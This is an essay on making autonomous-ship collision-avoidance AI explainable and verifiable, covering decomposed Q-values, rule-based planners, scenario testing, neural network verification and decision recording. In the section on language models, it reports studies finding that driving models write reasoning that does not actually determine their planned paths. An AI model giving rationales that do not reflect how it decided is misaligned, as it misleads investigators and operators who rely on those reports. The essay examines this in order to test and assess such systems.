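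Counterfactuals can support a firm but narrow finding. Using invented figures, an investigator might write, "Given the recorded inputs, this software version held its course. With the target's speed set at 12 knots instead of 11 and all other inputs recalculated to match, it ordered 15 degrees of starboard helm." Anyone with those inputs and that software version can check the statement, so both must have been kept. An engineer must also confirm that the altered encounter could happen at sea, and that no later safety filter changed the network's command before it reached the rudder.

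Even this finding covers only one command. It does not show whether the turn would have prevented the collision. To assess that, the investigator must simulate both ships from that moment on, with assumptions about what the other ship would have done. The finding also does not show which of the two speeds was correct. If the target was really making 12 knots, the investigator should examine the tracker, because the network may have responded correctly to a wrong position the tracker gave it.

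## The case for building systems whose reasons can be read directly

Anyone who explains a network by fitting a second model to it has to ask whether the second model is right. That question does not arise if the system chooses by comparing quantities that a navigator would recognise, such as the danger from each ship or the penalty for leaving the planned route. An investigator can then print the values of those quantities at the moment of the turn. Rudin recommends this kind of system.

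A directly readable reason must be a quantity that a navigator can understand and that determined the command, meaning that a different value would have led to a different manoeuvre. Many designs that their makers call explainable meet only one of these two conditions.

### One value for each ship

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, kept deep reinforcement learning but split the Q-value that guides it into parts. An actor network outputs the rudder angle, and a critic network estimates the Q-value of that angle. The critic learns from the rewards, and the actor learns to output angles to which the critic assigns high Q-values.

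An ordinary critic produces a single total. Theirs adds up separate values:

Q(s, a) = Q_wp(waypoint, a) + Q_ca(ship 1, a) + Q_ca(ship 2, a) + …

Q_wp is the value of progress towards the waypoint, the next point on the route, and depends only on the waypoint's relative position and bearing. Q_ca is the value of staying clear of one ship. The same network calculates Q_ca for every ship from ten numbers, including relative position and velocity, DCPA and TCPA. Both parts also use data from the four previous time steps. The two tasks do not need separate rewards during training, because each part receives only the data for its own task and so can learn only its share of the total reward.

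The reward depends on a zone around own ship, a 340-metre vessel. The zone reaches about 2.2 kilometres ahead, 1.1 kilometres to starboard and 540 metres to port and astern. Danger rises from 0 at the edge of the zone to 1 at the centre. Another ship halfway in lowers the reward by 1.0 per step if it is getting closer and by 0.35 if it is not, while steering straight for the waypoint adds 0.2. The reward has no term for the COLREGs, although the zone's wider starboard side penalises closeness to ships that own ship must usually give way to under Rule 15.

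Yoshioka and Hashimoto trained and tested the network in simulation with 0 to 6 other ships. The network sets the rudder every 5 seconds, to at most 5 degrees either side. Each run lasts 20 minutes. The simulator places the other ships on courses that would lead to a collision in 10 to 30 minutes, then shifts their positions and courses at random. No ship entered the zone in the test tracks they plot, but they report no success rate over a large set of encounters.

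A low Q_ca marks a ship as dangerous, but the value gives much more weight to immediate danger than to later danger. Training discounts each later step by a factor of 0.98, so a penalty ten minutes away counts for about 9 per cent of an immediate one. In the worked crossing, the target would enter the penalty zone after nearly 19 minutes, so the penalty would count for only about 1 per cent. An officer would already be planning the turn while the critic's value for that ship was still close to zero.

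The sum also leaves out anything that depends on two ships together, because no term receives data on both. For example, a turn that clears one ship may leave no room to clear another later. The critic gives each ship its own value, but the calculation behind that value is as hard to read as any other network's.

On board, the actor alone sets the rudder, so the critic's values also explain a command only if the actor has learned to follow them. The action is a single number, so an engineer can check this by running the critic at every half degree from 5 degrees port to 5 degrees starboard, which takes only 21 calculations. If the actor's angle is far from the one with the highest value, the values are not the reason for that command.

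### Comparing the turn with a straight rudder

Yoshioka and Hashimoto identify the purpose of a turn by subtracting the Q-values for a rudder angle of zero from the Q-values for the chosen angle. Zero is a sensible baseline because training adds a small penalty for using the rudder, so the network should keep it straight unless turning has some benefit. In one scenario, own ship turns right at 600 seconds and the collision-avoidance value rises. At 750 seconds it turns left, the waypoint value rises and the collision-avoidance value falls. This suggests that the left turn was meant to return the ship to its route, even though it slightly increased the danger.

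The baseline, Q(s, 0), is the value of keeping the rudder straight for only five seconds and then returning to the network's usual behaviour. It does not show what would have happened if the ship had held its course throughout, which investigators would want to know.

The second method works inside the actor. An attention mechanism gives each ship a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The actor uses these weights to average its encoded data on the ships, then calculates the rudder angle. The weights therefore take part in the decision, unlike the critic's values. In the same scenario, the highest weight went first to a ship on the left, then to one crossing from the right, and finally to a ship on the left in an overtaking encounter.

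By that time there was no collision left to avoid, yet the last ship had almost all the attention. Somebody has to receive the weight, even in an empty sea with one harmless ship in it. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore say that attention alone is not intention. They multiply the two numbers:

Intention toward ship i = Q_ca(ship i) × attention(ship i)

The index changed in the journal version, published in *Applied Ocean Research* in February 2025. Osaka Metropolitan University's *船同士の衝突を回避する自動運転システムを開発* (2025), the Japanese press release, describes the new index as attention multiplied by the change in danger caused by the chosen action. A poster by Yoshioka, in *説明可能な避航操船AIの開発* ("Development of an explainable collision-avoidance AI"), gives the formula, which multiplies attention by the difference between the Q-value of the chosen rudder angle and the lowest Q-value that any rudder angle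 would have produced for that ship.

Invented numbers for a crossing ship and an oncoming ship show the difference. Own ship has put its rudder 5 degrees to starboard.

| | Crossing ship | Oncoming ship |
|---|---|---|
| Q_ca with the chosen rudder angle | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Q_ca with a straight rudder | −5.5 | −5.2 |
| Lowest Q_ca at any rudder angle | −7.0 | −5.5 |
| Attention | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gain over a straight rudder | 1.5 | 0.2 |
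| 2024 index | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| Later index | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The 2024 index gives the two ships nearly equal values because both are dangerous. The later index attributes the turn almost entirely to the crossing ship, the one the turn helps to avoid. The press release describes a similar case, in which the network rated two ships ahead as dangerous but the index pointed to the one crossing from the right.

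The later index also has a fault. If own ship had kept its rudder straight, the crossing ship would still have scored 0.9, because doing nothing is better than the worst available turn. An investigator would be wrong to read that score as an attempt to avoid the ship. Measuring the gain over a straight rudder would correctly give zero.

The 2024 paper compared its two methods on one scenario. The methods showed a similar trend at around 600 seconds but diverged between about 200 and 500 seconds, and the paper doesn't establish which was right. It left evaluation by experts to future work, and Yoshioka's poster still lists evaluation by mariners as a next step. In Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025), Hashimoto says he thinks the explanations can earn the trust of maritime workers. His claim is weaker than the headline's,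 and neither the preprint nor the poster reports measuring trust.

### Attention as an explanation

Many other designs display attention weights as reasons, but it is easy to read too much into them. Suppose a network gives one ship a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, but the encoded value is 0.1 for the first ship and 1.0 for the second. The first ship contributes 0.08 to the weighted average and the second contributes 0.20, so the second has more than twice the effect with a quarter of the first ship's weight.

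*Interpretable UAV Collision Avoidance using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how hard attention maps can be to interpret. In one image, a drone's attention fell heavily on the walls farthest from it, which the paper interprets as the drone trying to keep its distance. In another, the attention missed an opening that would have been more useful to look at. This might mean that the drone had learned badly, or that the attention weights were a poor guide to what it had learned. The image alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but changing the opening and rerunning the network might.

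Attention can still be useful for other reasons. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022) added it to a simulated car's network, and the collision rate in training at an intersection fell from about 67 per cent to 20 per cent, though the car still collided in nearly 15 per cent of intersection tests. In roundabout tests, the success rate rose from 34 per cent to 84 per cent. Separating the other vehicles in the input evidently helped the network learn, so some structure that people can inspect may also improve performance.

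### Rules written as logic

A rule-based planner meets both conditions most directly, because an engineer can read the same rule the planner used to choose the manoeuvre. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express a duty such as "once a crossing from starboard begins, turn to starboard within a set time and keep clear until the risk has passed". A program can test each part of the statement and report which part failed.

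Writing the duty as an explicit rule makes every number in it visible. In the worked crossing, a rule that checked only the direction of the turn would accept the 5-degree turn that nearly causes a collision. The rule needs a minimum angle, so a court can later ask why the programmer chose that number. Fuzzy logic makes such thresholds less abrupt by allowing a statement such as "the target is close" to be partly true. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a system that uses fuzzy logic to combine distance, speed and manoeuvrability. It produces advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a confidence level.

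Real traffic is harder to handle because the COLREGs assign duties between pairs of ships, and those duties can conflict. If one ship is overtaking own ship while another crosses from starboard, own ship must stand on for the first by holding its course and give way to the second by turning. The rules don't specify which duty to break. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by ranking requirements only where the law does. Avoiding collision ranks above both giving way and standing on, but those two are not ranked against each other. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every requirement on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked one.

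Each ship's own aims, such as a short route, rank below all the legal duties, so saving distance can never justify breaking a rule, whereas in a weighted sum it could. A regulator or manufacturer can add a ranking that the law leaves open, such as putting giving way above standing on, and Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions never make an illegal outcome acceptable. Many existing programs already rank giving way above standing on, sometimes only implicitly.

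The method was tested on seven simulated encounters with two to four ships. For every rule that a ship broke in the agreed solution, the software could show either that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule or that a conflicting duty of higher or unranked priority had forced the breach. An inquiry could use these findings. But in the tests, each ship commits to a complete track before the encounter begins and coordinates with the others by exchanging messages, neither of which a crew on an ordinary freighter will do.

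### Costs that an investigator can print

A system that uses optimisation can have readable reasons without needing a rule for every case. The planner that Jose and colleagues explain tries fixed changes to the autopilot's course and speed settings, picks the one with the lowest total cost, follows it for five seconds and then repeats the process. The explanation is a short sentence built from a template. It cites only the largest cost advantage and gives the passing distance or the COLREGs rule number instead of the raw cost.

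An explanation that gives only the largest reason for a manoeuvre can be true and still omit something essential. Suppose a planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty. A 30-degree turn to starboard scores 2 for collision risk, 0 for breaking rules and 6 for leaving the route, a total of 8. A 10-degree turn to port scores 5, 4 and 1, a total of 10. The starboard turn's largest advantage is in the rules, so the explanation would cite Rule 15. Yet if collision risk were left out, the planner would have chosen the port turn, because its total would be 5 and the starboard turn's would be 6. Supervisors may prefer one reason at a time, but investigators should ask for all the penalties, their weights and the manoeuvres that the planner never considered.

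### Hybrids

Hybrid designs constrain a learned policy with rules. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) expresses the traffic rules and their priorities as a statechart, a diagram of situations and the events that lead from one to the next. The program works out where the other ships could go, removes every action it can't verify as compliant and lets the network choose among the rest. Networks trained without this filter often broke the rules and collided, even when their training had taken the rules into account.

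The filter's reasons are readable, but they explain only why it removed certain actions. They fully explain the manoeuvre if one action remains, but if a dozen remain, the choice among them is as opaque as before. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses written rules only during training, which may produce a better-behaved network but doesn't make the finished policy easier to read.

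For a starboard turn in the worked crossing, the designs would leave an investigator with different reasons:

| Design | Reason available for the turn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshioka and Hashimoto's network | The turn improved the value for the crossing ship by more than it reduced the value for the waypoint | Why the values were what they were, and which rule applied |
| Explicit rules | The target was to starboard on a nearly steady bearing with a DCPA of 0.25 miles, so Rule 15 required own ship to give way | Why the programmer chose those thresholds |
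| Visible costs | A 30-degree starboard turn passes 1.33 miles away, astern of the target. A 10-degree port turn passes 0.78 miles away, ahead of it, and incurs the cost for breaking Rule 15 | Why the costs had those weights |
| Rule filter around a network | The filter had removed holding course and turning to port | Why the network chose this turn from those that remained |

### Language models that write their reasons

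Since 2025, researchers have tried a different approach, in which a language model recommends a manoeuvre and explains why in ordinary words. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) uses a model that calls other programs for navigation data, assembles their results into a prompt and recommends manoeuvres in line with the COLREGs. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) presents NaviMind, which answers questions about video from a vessel. For a boat directly ahead, a general-purpose model advised slowing down and waiting, while NaviMind retrieved and cited Rule 14 and recommended a turn to starboard.

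*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers the interval between an alarm and a remote operator taking over, and reports a trial of it on the water. Conventional software draws several short tracks that stay on navigable water. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then picks one or keeps the vessel where it is, and writes a brief rationale. The model can respond to things that geometric planners ignore, such as a vessel on fire or a flag marking a diver. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, its choices matched people's judgements better than simple geometric rules did.

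These reasons are the easiest to read, but they may not have determined the action. The clearest tests of this come from cars. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) examined two driving models that write out their reasoning and plan a path for the car. The researchers replaced the reasoning with text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned path hardly changed as long as the model had either the camera images or the record of the car's own motion. Deleting the reasoning also made little difference. For one of the models, AlpaMayo-1.5, the text had no measurable influence in any configuration.

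The likely cause is the models' design. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving systems, explains that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. The text and the path may then both be sensible and agree with each other, even though the text is not the reason for the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a test that removes the object mentioned in the reasoning from the image, then runs the model again to see whether the text and the path both change.

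Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decided. When people rated a leading model's reasoning, higher ratings did not consistently go with better paths. Additional training raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over one baseline and 18 per cent over another, while driving performance stayed competitive. Developers can therefore improve faithfulness, though the gains here were modest.

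The test is no harder to run on ship systems than on others. An engineer could take the worked crossing example, replace "the target is to starboard, so give way" with "the target must give way, so hold course", and see whether the recommended manoeuvre changes. The evaluation by Christensen and colleagues did not include this test, though it covered scene understanding, agreement with people, distance from fires and the handover to an operator. Until a maker has run such a test on its own system, an inquiry should treat the written rationale as a description of the decision, not as evidence of what caused it. The list of candidate tracks and the number of the one selected are better evidence, because separate software carries out that selection.

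### Dense traffic, seamanship and perception

The usual objection to readable planners is that they will cope badly with crowded water. Yoshioka's poster describes rule-based methods as easy to understand but difficult to apply to complex situations. The objection has some support, because the number of options to compare can grow quickly with the number of ships. Lercher and colleagues mostly compare every combination of the ships' possible tracks. With 41 tracks each, three ships have 68,921 combinations and six would have 4.75 billion. Lercher and colleagues also offer a quicker method in which the ships revise their plans in turn, but it is not guaranteed to settle on an answer.

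Yoshioka and Hashimoto's later work moved towards performance. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Experienced captains vs. conventional AI* (2026) describes a planner they helped create, which learned from the recorded manoeuvres of a training ship in Japan's Seto Inland Sea. The planner has no explicit objectives to balance, so it has no list of costs to print. According to the university, it handled coastlines, narrow channels and any number of ships in simulation, and complied consistently with the collision rules in encounter tests. It also kept to the right in the Akashi Strait, a local convention it had not been programmed to follow.

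This is a real advance, but it doesn't show that readable planners are less safe, because the researchers compared their planner with two other learned systems. A comparison with a readable planner on the same encounters would be more useful. Designers could also combine the two approaches, using a learned model to generate possible tracks and a readable scoring function to choose among them. The scores would explain why a track was chosen, but not why the model didn't generate a better one. The case for an unreadable policy is weak in open water with one or two ships, but whether one is justified in a crowded strait is still an open question.

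Another objection is that some of the COLREGs are hard to formalise. Rule 2 refers to the ordinary practice of seamen, usually called good seamanship, which no formula captures. In one multi-ship trial of Jose and colleagues' planner, three of the four officers rejected its proposal because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break a rule. JSTRA (2026), Japan's ship technology research association, describes an assessment process that leaves room for such judgement, in which experts use a bridge simulator to review cases where the calculated result is not a clear pass or fail.

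Training a policy on a reward still requires someone to interpret what a safe distance is. Yoshioka and Hashimoto had to set how far their zone extends to starboard, and their figure of 3.2 ship lengths is as much an interpretation as any threshold in a rule. In a readable planner, an expert can at least find such a figure and dispute it. A planner that learns from captains doesn't need the figure written down, but it may copy their bad habits along with their seamanship, and nobody could find either by reading the planner.

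The most serious objection is that a readable planner doesn't explain errors in perception. If the detector or the tracker loses a ship, the planner can steer into it even though its reasoning is correct for the data it received. An engineer still needs tests on the images and methods for explaining trained networks to find out why a detector missed a fishing boat against a bright sky.

A readable planner's reasons include premises that someone can check. If the tracker in the worked crossing example reported 13 knots instead of 11, the planner's stated reason would include the 13, and an investigator could compare that figure with the other ship's own records and trace the error to the tracker. A network that turns camera images directly into rudder commands may never calculate the target's speed as a separate number, leaving the investigator no figure to compare with those records.

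## The case for relying on testing and proof

Even a ship with an interpretable planner depends on a camera detector that nobody can interpret, so some of the evidence for its safety has to come from elsewhere. Some engineers would judge the whole ship by evidence that it behaves safely within stated limits, such as a maximum wind strength or number of ships nearby. They consider an explanation unnecessary, because a ship that handles every encounter within its limits is safe whether or not anyone can say how. An explanation is not sufficient either, because the explanation for every turn can be accurate even when the ship turns too late.

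### Trustworthy or explainable

The terms of this debate come from *Trustworthy versus explainable AI in autonomous vessels* (2019), by Jon Arne Glomsrud and colleagues. Glomsrud works for DNV, which certifies ships against technical standards. According to Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, the paper treated trustworthy AI as a broader concept than explainable AI, and made trustworthiness depend on giving different users the types of explanation they need. Its argument was therefore milder than its title, which suggests a choice between the two.

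Glomsrud and Bach (2023) argue in *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* that people should trust an autonomous system because of assurance, which they define as "grounds for justified confidence" that come from evidence and knowledge. They call assurance the only proven way to help people trust such a system neither too little nor too much. They still describe explanations as a human need. In a ferry trial, for example, passengers became uneasy when the vessel stopped on the water for no clear reason. An explanation might have reassured them, but it would not have shown that stopping was safe.

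DNV (2026) has since recommended structured arguments that tie a claim such as "the system is safe" to evidence that others can check. It also considers a single approval insufficient, because updates and changing conditions can invalidate old evidence. DNV sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Stach and colleagues go further than DNV by proposing an audit based on test outputs.

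### Generating encounters

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where a collision does no damage and engineers can repeat every test after a software update. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) describes DNV's free program for creating test encounters between ships. The user sets own ship's position, course and speed and chooses a type of encounter, such as a crossing. The program picks a meeting time 10 to 20 minutes ahead, calculates where own ship will be by then and puts the target ship there or nearby. It then chooses the target's speed and initial bearing and works backwards to find its starting position. If the result is the wrong type of encounter, or the target's path crosses land, the program tries again.

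Suppose, in an encounter close to the worked crossing, that own ship steers north at 12 knots, the target makes 11 knots from an initial bearing of 45 degrees, and they will collide in 20 minutes if neither acts. Own ship will cover 4 miles in that time and the target 3.67, so the target has to start 5.16 miles away and steer slightly north of west.

DNV's standard set has 55 situations, each with one to three other ships. Pedersen and colleagues chose them using historical traffic, interviews with navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. The situations cover head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters between ships under engine power and in sight of one another, so they leave out Rule 19, which applies in fog. An older set of 22 situations, which Imazu proposed in 1987, fixes every ship's position and speed and makes all the ships meet at the same point and time, which is unlikely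 at sea.

Small variations matter because they can change both what the system does and what it should do. By default, DNV's program treats two courses as head-on if they are within 5 degrees of opposite. Suppose a target approaches from slightly to port. If its course is 4 degrees off opposite, own ship has to turn to starboard, but if it is 6 degrees off, the program may classify the encounter as a crossing in which own ship has to hold its course. The user can change the 5-degree threshold, so the same manoeuvre can pass or fail depending on that setting.

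Testers can also take encounters from records of real traffic or past accidents. *Ship traffic encounter scenarios generation* (Bolbot et al., 2021) proposes combining statistical sampling with traffic data and studies of how ships manoeuvre.

### Scoring compliance

A program that tests thousands of encounters also has to mark them. Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues describe one method in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022). They write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance. The score is the margin by which the ship meets the requirement at its worst moment. For the requirement "always stay more than D miles from the target", it is:

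score = lowest value during the run of (distance − D)

A positive score is a pass and a negative score is a failure. If several requirements must all hold, the lowest of their scores counts, after scaling to make miles and degrees comparable. Two possible values of D give these scores for the worked crossing:

| Own ship's action | Closest approach (miles) | Score if D = 0.5 | Score if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
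| Holds course and speed | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Turns 5° to starboard at once | 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.98 |
| Turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.33 | +0.83 | +0.33 |
| Turns 30° to starboard after ten minutes | 0.58 | +0.08 | −0.42 |
| Turns 10° to port at once | 0.78 | +0.28 | −0.22 |

Whether the late starboard turn passes depends on D, which the COLREGs do not specify. The port turn passes at half a mile even though it crosses the target's bow, so the evaluator needs a separate requirement for Rule 15. Testing therefore requires people to put numbers on the rules, just as programming a planner does. A regulator can at least set these numbers once and apply them to every maker.

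The scores can also guide the search for failures. Torben and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts the scores of encounters they have not yet run and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They next simulate an encounter where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. The search stops when it finds a failure or has covered the chosen range of encounters to a set level of confidence.

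### The tests at MARIN

In October 2026, MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* reported a test of a commercial system on the 55 situations at MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute. The test assessed collision avoidance, compliance with the COLREGs and the return to the planned route. MARIN also tested the software in dense recorded traffic, near the shore, among fishing vessels and in random encounters.

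The report appears to be the vendor's own account. It says that MARIN obtained performance scores but gives none of them. The headline's "validates" is too strong, because MarineLink describes a testbed that is still in development and will be able to validate such systems "once mature". A buyer can learn from the report that Robosys submitted its software to an outside test, which is to the company's credit, but not how well the software performed.

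Test results would be more useful if makers published them in a common format. DNV's *maritime-schema* is an open file format for an encounter's starting situation, the system's planned response and the simulated tracks. If a maker released files in this format, anyone could run another system on the same encounters or score the tracks against a different passing distance.

Passing all 55 situations would be only a first step. Pedersen and colleagues intend the standard set for quick screening, and if a system fails any situation, its maker has to update the software and run the whole set again. The situations are public, so a developer can tune a system to pass them. Even if they were a random sample of real encounters, which they are not, passing all 55 would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate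 above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

Rare failures matter more for software than for a single crew. Pedersen and colleagues warn that some situations may arise only after 100 or even 1,000 years of operation, long after sea trials have ended. A fleet of 1,000 ships running the same software accumulates 1,000 years of operation every year, so it could encounter such a situation annually. Stakeholders expect autonomous ships to be at least as safe as conventional ones, but that expectation is hard to turn into a measurable requirement.

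### Testing with noisy sensors

Simulated encounters often give the system perfect information about the other ships. *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships* (Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris, 2024) tests what happens when the information is noisy. The study used deep reinforcement learning to train a simulated 175-metre container ship to avoid one stationary obstacle. The ship detects it with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar reaches 1,341 metres, which gives about two minutes' warning at the ship's speed of 20 knots.

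The simulator adds a random error to every distance, with a variance set between 0 and 25 square metres for each training run. A variance of 25 means a typical error of about 5 metres. Lee and colleagues trained one agent that received the variance as an input and another that did not. They then raised the variance beyond the training range until each agent failed one of two requirements. The ship had to stay within 12.7 metres of its path until it detected the obstacle, and always remain more than 12.7 metres from the obstacle.

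| Noise variance (m²) | Closest distance, agent that receives the variance (m) | Closest distance, agent that does not (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 42.9 | 19.6 |
| 40 | 53.6 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 58.1 | 11.4 |

The agent that received the variance met both requirements up to 58 square metres, 132 per cent above the highest value in training. The other agent met them up to 44 square metres, 76 per cent above. These limits correspond to typical errors of about 7.6 and 6.6 metres, so the difference is smaller than it looks in percentages. Past its limit, the first agent began to wander off its path before it detected the obstacle but still kept clear of it, whereas the second came too close. The first agent also made larger turns in noisier conditions, as a cautious officer would.

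A further test varied the actual measurement noise and the noise level reported to the first agent separately. Reporting noise when the measurements were clean changed the agent's rudder commands about three times as much as adding noise and reporting none. The agent's caution therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. The simulator supplied the true value in the experiment, but a real ship would have to estimate it, and as Zhang and colleagues warn, trackers can understate their own error.

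Lee and colleagues say they "verified" robustness, meaning that the agents met the requirements in simulation, not that they were proved to always meet them. The requirements were also lenient. The lidar is in the middle of a ship 25.4 metres wide, so an obstacle 12.7 metres abeam of it is touching the hull. The simulation had no wind, waves or current, and no other ship under way.

Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) later studied a similar question with moving traffic. They built a simulator that adds noise and other errors to ships' true positions, and used it to examine how these errors degrade collision avoidance. From such results, a maker could state and monitor a limit, such as the largest tracking error at which the system still meets its requirements.

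### What aviation did

Aviation has taken both testing and proof further. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that advise an aircraft how to manoeuvre when another comes too close. Its designers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results, then worked backwards from possible collisions to calculate the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation. They stored these penalties in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the lowest penalty. The entries resemble Q-values with the sign reversed, but the designers calculated them from a written model rather than by trial and error.

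The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, needs a table too large for many onboard computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the table, which cut the storage about a thousandfold. But the networks only approximate the table, so checking it was no longer enough to establish what the aircraft would do.

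In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. An engineer writes a property the network should satisfy, for example that it never advises that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The researchers' program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input within the stated ranges that breaks the property. If none exists, the program has proved the property for every input in those ranges, including the infinitely many that no test will try. Otherwise it produces a counterexample, a specific situation in which the network gives the wrong advice.

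The search is possible because each internal unit outputs its total if the total is positive and zero if it is not. Fixing which case applies to every unit turns the network into a set of linear equations that standard methods can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by solving the equations with the cases left open, correcting units whose outputs are wrong, and splitting a unit into its two cases only when the corrections don't work.

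Katz and colleagues proved several properties this way, though some proofs took many hours and a few searches ran out of time. They also found a counterexample to one property. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was to turn gently left, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or report no conflict, but for at least one input it did neither.

A comparable property for a ship might be "With a target 4 to 6 miles away and 40 to 50 degrees to starboard, on any course and speed within these ranges, the policy never orders port rudder." A proof of that would be stronger evidence than any number of simulated crossings, but it would cover only one rudder command at a time, and a series of commands that each meet their properties can still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole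 encounters with the aircraft networks and found some that ended in collision, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight.

Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also make a proof's guarantee false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs for which this happened.

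Verification programs have since become much faster. By 2022, teams in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition were working on an image network with about 138 million parameters, but the properties were narrow, such as whether the network's answer stays the same when a few pixels change. Lee and colleagues' steering network has only 57 inputs and 1,200 internal units, so its size is probably not the main obstacle to proving something useful about it. Proofs about whole encounters are much harder, because each command changes the next input and other ships respond. Nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that contain a fishing boat, so nobody can prove that a detector will always find one.

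### Searching for the likeliest failure

When proof isn't possible, testers can search for the failures that matter most. Ritchie Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). Their program controls the random events in the simulator, such as small changes in how each aircraft flies. It uses a form of reinforcement learning to find sequences that end in a near collision, and it earns a higher score for likelier sequences.

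The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its events, so the program adds the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose a collision at sea could result from one sensor error with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or from three common problems in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The logarithms total −9.2 for the sensor error and −6.9 for the three problems, so the search ranks the three problems higher. They are ten times as likely as the sensor error, but random testing would still produce them only about once in a thousand runs.

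Work on ships has begun to use a related search. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* describes a method that searches for encounters in which the ship breaks a rule, then trains the network on them. The experiments involved two vessels on open water and did not cover crowded straits, where the case for a learned policy is strongest.

### Explaining one collision with tests

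A pass rate does not explain an individual accident. If a system avoids collision in 99,990 of 100,000 simulated crossings and then hits a ferry, investigators can tell from the pass rate that such a collision was rare in the simulator, but not whether the tracker lost the ferry or the policy turned the ship too late.

Defenders of testing can reply that engineers can find out why the ship turned late without a verbal reason from the system. They can reproduce the failure from the recorded inputs, then give the policy the ferry's true track in place of the tracker's estimate. If the ship now turns in time, the tracker's error caused the late turn. If it still turns late, they can vary the ferry's speed and bearing to find out how far the problem extends. They then retrain the faulty part, rerun the failed encounter and its variations, and repeat all the earlier tests to check that nothing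 else has got worse.

This reply is convincing, and it gives a safety investigation much of what it needs. It also narrows the dispute, because engineers check a counterfactual explanation in the same way, by changing an input and rerunning the software. The defenders of testing reject only the demand for a readable account of how the network works. They are right that a repair doesn't require one, but without it, retraining may correct the encounters that engineers thought to vary and leave the same fault in others. An independent tester should therefore reserve some variations that the maker has never seen.

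Unforeseen conditions are a more serious problem, because simulations and proofs cover only the conditions that someone thought to specify. Lee and colleagues note that water droplets can produce false lidar echoes that look like obstacles, but the noise they simulate only makes true distances slightly longer or shorter. An agent could therefore pass every noise test and still swerve to avoid spray. DNV's answer is to keep monitoring the system in service and update the evidence, which is sensible but means that some failures will first appear at sea.

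Explanations can help before that happens. For example, the SHAP results for Remman and Lekkas's wheeled robot gave a reason to test it on another map. A regulator should not accept such an explanation in place of test results, but a maker who never looks inside the network misses an easy way to find out what else to test.

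## The case for recording decisions so that they can be replayed

Rerunning a failed encounter requires the inputs from that encounter, and so does explaining it with counterfactuals or SHAP. Without those inputs, an expert can study how the network behaves in general but cannot find out what it did in the collision. Supporters of recording therefore treat the choice of explanation method as a later question. Investigators first need to know what the system sensed, what it inferred about the traffic, which manoeuvres it evaluated, what it commanded and who could have intervened.

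*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The roboticist Alan Winfield later wrote, in Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021), that without one it would be "more or less impossible" to investigate robot accidents. That is too strong for ships, because other vessels and shore stations usually have radar and AIS recordings of the same encounter. Those recordings show the ship's track, but not what its navigation system detected or calculated.

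### What a voyage data recorder keeps

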